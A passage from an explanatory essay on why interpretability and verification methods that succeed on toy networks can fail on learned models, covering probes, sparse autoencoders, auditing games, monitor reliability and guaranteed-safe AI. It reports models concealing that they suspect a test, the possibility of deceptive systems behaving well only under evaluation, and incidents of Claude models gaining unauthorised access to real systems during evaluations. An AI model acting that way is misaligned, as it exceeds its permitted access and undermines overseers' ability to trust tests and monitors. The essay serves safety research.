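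DT-Net often has trouble with mazes whose start has several exits, but dead-end filling does not. The explanation that DT-Net uses dead-end filling is therefore accurate for one family of mazes and fails for another that looks almost the same. The tests that gave 98.8% agreement could not have revealed this if every maze in them started at a dead end.

Training on more varied mazes helped only partly. Even a very small number of loops in the training mazes greatly improved overall accuracy, but the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues couldn't match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm. Training that makes a network more capable can therefore make it harder to explain.

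Designed networks fail on new inputs too. One network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified finds shortest paths exactly up to a distance of 4,096. On a path made of steps of length 5, it first goes wrong at step 820, where the distance reaches 4,100. The team predicted this from the weights before running the test, but nobody predicted that DT-Net would have trouble with the starting point. Distribution shift caused both failures, and the provenance gap made DT-Net's failure harder to foresee.

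Distribution shift can't explain every case. For the 432-parameter network, ARC used lists from the same source as the network's training data, so the explanation failed on familiar inputs. For lie detectors, shift and provenance are both plausible causes. Cooney and colleagues partly separated the two by inducing the same secret with prompts and with training, and the apparent cause differed between probes.

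### Size

Larger networks can have more cases to check. Comparing two of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifiers comes close to isolating this effect. The verifier timed out more than twice as often on the wider one. VGG-16 is an exception, because the same verifier returned a result for every query about it despite its size.

These methods can fail even on small networks. ARC still can't fully explain the 432-parameter network. The Sokoban network is about 3,000 times larger, and researchers have explained much of how it plans, though not precisely enough to meet ARC's stricter standard.

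Increasing a network's size can sometimes help. When Huang and Rajan widened recurrent networks while holding the strength of feature learning constant, networks with different starting weights became more alike in their activations, weights and behaviour. An explanation of one network may therefore apply to others more often when the networks are wide. This doesn't make wide networks easier to explain, since many networks can learn the same solution without anyone understanding it. The networks were also far simpler than language models.

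Deception probes are another exception, since Boxo and colleagues found them more accurate on larger models. Larger models may represent the difference between true and false statements more clearly, which would make it easier for a probe to detect.

### Answering the wrong question

Some methods correctly check a property that turns out not to be the one people cared about. This happens when nobody can write down the property they want, or when they write down a slightly different one, as the engineers did with one of the aircraft properties. Researchers can test for this cause by keeping the network fixed and changing the property.

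Researchers studying a Sokoban-playing network found its plans but, using much the same tools, found no separate goal that they could replace. The fact that the weights were learned can't fully explain this failure, because the researchers found the plans in the same weights. They knew that a plan should look like a route across the board, but they had no equally clear description of a goal.

This problem doesn't depend on training. If a handwritten agent always walks right along a corridor, its behavior doesn't show whether it seeks the coin or the exit. Zombori and colleagues also showed, with their hidden switch, that a designed network can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

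*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which a researcher reads a concept from a network's activations and then reports that the network uses it. The paper distinguishes this from a deeper problem, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Sometimes the cause is limited evidence, as when a probe could have relied on any of several patterns. In other cases, several pathways in the network can each produce the output on their own, so experiments on different pathways can support different explanations.

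Some gaps would have remained even with a better question. Gupta and colleagues used ACDC to look for the same kind of known circuit in the compiled and semi-synthetic networks, and its scores still differed between the two.

### Scores that a failing method can earn

A method that does well in a toy domain and badly on a learned model may never have worked, if the original test was easy to pass. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many regions at once.

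The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. A probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about films, but it passed on information about the words in each review. In such cases, beating chance makes a method look successful even though little of the result depends on training, as a comparison with the random network shows.

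In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and randomized language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some randomized versions, they replaced each block of weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, which preserved the architecture and the typical size of the weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe the features, and measured how well the descriptions predicted which words activated each feature.

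The score is itself a check that worked less well on larger networks. Scores for trained and random weights overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for the smallest, and earlier work had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well.

The test could still fail, since scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a different random embedding. The descriptions of features in the random networks were therefore accurate, but many of those features responded to only one or two words. A measure of how many different words activated each feature did distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but still to only a few in random ones.

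Korznikov and colleagues suggest how an autoencoder can get a good reconstruction score without finding the right features. They noticed that the reconstruction error stops falling early in training, while the feature directions are still close to their random starting points. Small adjustments to tens of thousands of directions may be enough to reconstruct the activations well.

Random weights can also make a method look better than it would on a trained network. For example, the advantage over sampling that Wu and colleagues found on random networks may be smaller on trained ones. Comparing random and trained networks of the same width and depth would show how much of the advantage remains after training.

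Weak scoring doesn't explain the timeouts and counterexamples in formal verification, which can be observed directly. It also doesn't explain the success with Sokoban, where editing the agent's plan changed its moves far more often than edits in random directions did.

### Selection

Some decline would appear even if toys and learned models were equally easy to verify. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of a method, each 70% accurate, and toy test scores are typically off by 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, but its expected score when tested again is 70%. The 9-point drop comes entirely from selecting the highest scorer, so it would happen on a second toy as well as on a language model.

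Researchers also tune their methods to the toy models they have, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. ACDC's developers evaluated it partly on compiled networks, so tuning may explain some of its better scores there. To separate these effects from other causes, researchers need to test a method on new toy models of the same kind. If it does just as well on those but worse on learned models, tuning and selective publication can't explain much of the decline.

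Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this kind of test on their method for writing networks. After the original 15 specifications, they generated 30 more at random and fixed the scoring rules before the language model wrote anything. They certified 25 of the 30 first attempts as exact, about the same share as in the original set. This is good evidence that the original result was not luck, although the new tasks came from familiar families such as calendars and check digits. The Sokoban explanation passed a looser test when four more networks turned out to have similar planning structures.

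Selection also can't easily explain the largest failures. BatchTopK recovered almost none of the planted features, and a lucky earlier test probably wouldn't account for a failure that large. The trouble with the 432-parameter network didn't follow an inflated score either, because ARC never had a good estimate of its accuracy.

Selection can also exaggerate the decline. Some researchers deliberately chose hard cases, such as Jia and Rinard's dimmed images, which makes failure look more common than it would be on ordinary inputs. A surprising failure of a popular method is also easier to publish than a routine success. The eight cases are therefore better evidence of why methods degrade than of how often they do.

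## What evidence would justify trusting a method on a learned model

A good result in a toy domain is some evidence that a method will work on learned models. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often a method that fails on learned models would get the same result.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose we give a new method a 20% chance of working on learned models. Suppose also that methods that work on learned models pass a certain toy test 95% of the time, and methods that don't pass it 60% of the time. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

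Out of 1,000 such methods, 200 work, and 190 of those pass. Of the 800 that don't work, 480 pass. Only 190 of the 670 methods that pass work, so a pass raises our estimate of the chance that a method works from 20% to about 28%.

The test would be much more informative if fewer of the methods that don't work could pass it. If only 10% of them passed, 80 would pass along with the 190 that do work, and a pass would raise the estimate to about 70%. If instead every working method passed, with no other change, a pass would raise the estimate to only about 29%.

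In the original test, a failure is more informative than a pass. Only 10 of the 330 methods that fail work on learned models, so the estimated chance that a failing method works drops to about 3%. This supports the Tracr team's advice to treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. Passing more tests of the same kind may add little evidence, because a method that passes one by exploiting tidy weights will probably pass the next the same way.

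The number of trials also matters. A detector that misses 10% of planted flaws would still find 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time, so a perfect score on 30 trials only rules out miss rates above about 10% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 detections in a row. The limit applies only to flaws of the kind tested, and thirty variations on flattery in one base model count as fewer than thirty independent trials.

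*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of finishing the test without any. The paper also warns that the result may stop holding if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

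### Harder tests

Researchers can choose tests that a bad method is less likely to pass. Seven such tests follow, roughly in order of how close they come to real use.

The easiest evidence to get comes from controls that use random weights or the raw input. These controls rule out results that come from the architecture or the data instead of what the network learned. But a method can depend on what the network learned and still describe it incorrectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, that has to beat specific rival explanations. For example, the explanation that a mouse in a maze seeks the cheese should predict its moves better than the explanation that it heads for the top right, not just better than chance.

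Testing on semi-synthetic networks, such as those in INTERPBENCH, rules out a method that works only on compiled weights. But their special training may have side effects, such as the very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues found, and a method that passes may still fail on a much larger network.

People who build a test model know what to look for, and they may adjust a method until it finds the answer. Auditing games prevent this by having one team plant a flaw and another team look for it without being told what it is. Giving the same model to several teams also helps show whether a finding depends partly on who did the audit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging study in which research groups reached different results from the same data and question. But a blind test with a planted flaw can't establish that the method would find a flaw nobody planted.

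Researchers can also register predictions before they intervene on a network, so that they can't adjust an explanation afterwards to fit the results. Suppose an agent can make four moves, and researchers predict its move after each of ten edits to its activations. Someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. But if most edits don't change the move, someone could do well by always predicting "no change", so random guessing is too weak a baseline. Edits are most useful when competing explanations predict different moves. Even a perfect record covers only the kinds of edit and input that the researchers tried. For example, the dead-end-filling explanation of DT-Net matched nearly all of the network's outputs but didn't account for its trouble with some starting points.

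Another kind of bridging evidence would be a synthetic score that predicts a real one. SynthSAEBench reproduces patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. A stronger test would be to rank five new autoencoder designs on synthetic data, publish the ranking, and then check whether they rank in the same order on a language model. That would happen by chance only once in 120 attempts, so a match would be strong evidence that the benchmark is related to real performance. The test would still depend on a trustworthy score for the language model, and partly random autoencoders can do well on several current scores. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the best design is good enough to use.

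A proof or explanation can also be right about the weights that researchers studied but wrong about the deployed system, which may round numbers differently or use compressed weights. Repeating the experiments on the deployed system catches some of these differences. A proof that covers the actual program and its arithmetic can rule them out, but such proofs are still impractical for large networks. Neither approach helps if researchers chose the wrong property to check.

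### Flaws that nobody planted

The last test uses a flaw that nobody planted and that has been confirmed by other means. A detector that finds it can't be relying on traces left by planting.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the language model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand.

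Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The tool's descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was taking a test but didn't say so. The team supported these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and varied prompts. In audits of a deliberately misaligned model, the tool also helped AI investigators do better than those using the baseline methods.

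The planted flaw lets the team calculate a success rate, and the Opus findings suggest that the tool isn't limited to planted flaws. But the Opus findings are case studies by a company examining its own model. They don't show how often the tool misses a model's suspicion that it is being tested, or falsely reports one.

Real incidents could supply more cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, another Claude model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow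 task. It planned an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR. In October it published further examples of unintended actions from evaluations and internal use.

Researchers could mix records of such incidents with records of ordinary runs, remove the labels, and test whether a detector can separate them. This would be a blind test on flaws that nobody planted, but it would leave out incidents that nobody noticed, where a detector would be most useful.

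### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers doubt that any amount of testing would justify trust in a very capable system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Their alternative, guaranteed-safe AI, has three components:

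- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that people find acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

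The proposal is particularly useful for learned models because the verifier can check what the network produces without anyone having to understand the network. Suppose a language model translates a program from one programming language into another. A proof that both programs behave identically is equally good whether or not anyone knows how the model wrote the translation, so the provenance gap no longer matters here.

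Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three components separately. Their verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound limit on the probability of failure at level 9. A proof that an image classifier's label is stable would reach level 9, but its specification would probably get only 3 out of 7, the level for handwritten rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to express.

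A guarantee can also fail because the world model is wrong. If the probability of an error in the world model is at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps should hold with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1%, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Critics mainly target this dependence on a world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantial critiques. Dickson argues that the guarantees will apply only to simplified and uncertain approximations of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers obtained a guarantee that the lander's onboard software was free of certain design errors, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer.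 He also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions to make precise predictions.

Hatfield-Dodds is particularly sceptical about biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

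According to the defence, a world model doesn't have to be exact. A model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and that limit may be all a safety proof needs. Engineers can also monitor the real system and switch to a more cautious controller if the data depart from the model. One example in the defence is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation imitated the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although the approximation had no certified limit on its error.

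This reply is more convincing for springs than for people. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that reliably includes everything people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. But as with interval arithmetic, wide ranges can be correct and still too loose to prove anything useful. If a model allows readers to react to advice in almost any way, hardly any advice can be proved harmless.

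Writing the specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful. Checking this rule would not require predicting the consequences of the advice, but it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. The guarantee would depend on detectors much like those that are unreliable at catching lies a model was trained to tell.

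The best candidates for guaranteed-safe AI are therefore tasks with requirements that engineers can write down. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser can't produce any pathogen on a list is a plausible example, but guaranteeing that it can't produce anything harmful would require a detailed model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that this is starting to happen, with language models making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. Automating proofs weakens the objection that verification takes too much expert work, but it doesn't provide the world model or the specification.

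### Explaining small networks first

ARC aims to explain small trained networks before relying on explanations of large ones. A small trained network is a learned model, so a full explanation of one would be evidence that a method can handle weights nobody designed. Researchers can also check the explanation very accurately by running the network on every input, or on as many as they need, which they can't do for a language model.

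Rare failures are the strongest argument for wanting a full explanation. A tool can be useful on hundreds of real tasks and still miss a failure that occurs only when three one-in-a-million conditions coincide. An explanation of the whole network could reveal such a failure without anyone triggering it. If researchers can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, a plausible account of a much larger one probably omits something, even if nobody can identify what.

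Christiano's low estimate of ARC's chances suggests that this approach may take too long. Success on small networks also wouldn't show that the method works on large ones.

Cammarata is more optimistic about large models and doesn't think researchers need to start small. He argues that they can already understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. He wants them to study units and circuits directly, and test their explanations with very large numbers of experiments, before building tools that extract hypothetical features. Researchers could register their predictions in advance by writing down what a thousand randomly chosen units do and how editing each one would change the model's output on new text, then publish the misses along with the hits. Good results would support his claim about individual units, but explaining how the units produce an answer together would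 require further tests.

### Starting with real tasks

Other researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a current problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, recommends proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models in place of a larger safety problem. The talk cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

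Testing a method on a learned model from the start is attractive because, if the method finds a real problem in a current system and someone confirms it, nobody has to argue that the result carries over from a toy domain. Researchers also discover failures sooner, before they have spent years improving a method that works only on synthetic data.

Anthropic's interpretability team gave further reasons when it changed its priorities in December 2026. Lindsey writes that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, because models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigating real incidents also often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking"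 when it acted. The team therefore wants tools that can help within 6 to 18 months.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

How much evidence a tool needs depends on how people use it. An investigator who uses a tool to find leads can confirm each one by other means, so the tool only has to be right often enough to be worth using. A company that uses the same tool to declare a model safe needs to know how often the tool misses problems. Success on real tasks is good evidence for the first use but much weaker evidence for the second, because nobody has a full list of the problems to check the tool's findings against.

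Combining several imperfect tools could reduce misses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the failure rates of redundant components multiply if the failures are independent, so two monitors that each miss 10% of problems would together miss only 1%. But monitors for the same model may share a weakness. The Apollo probe and the detector that asks unrelated questions both did badly on the model that hid its belief about the user's gender. Developers would therefore have to measure how often their monitors miss the same problem.
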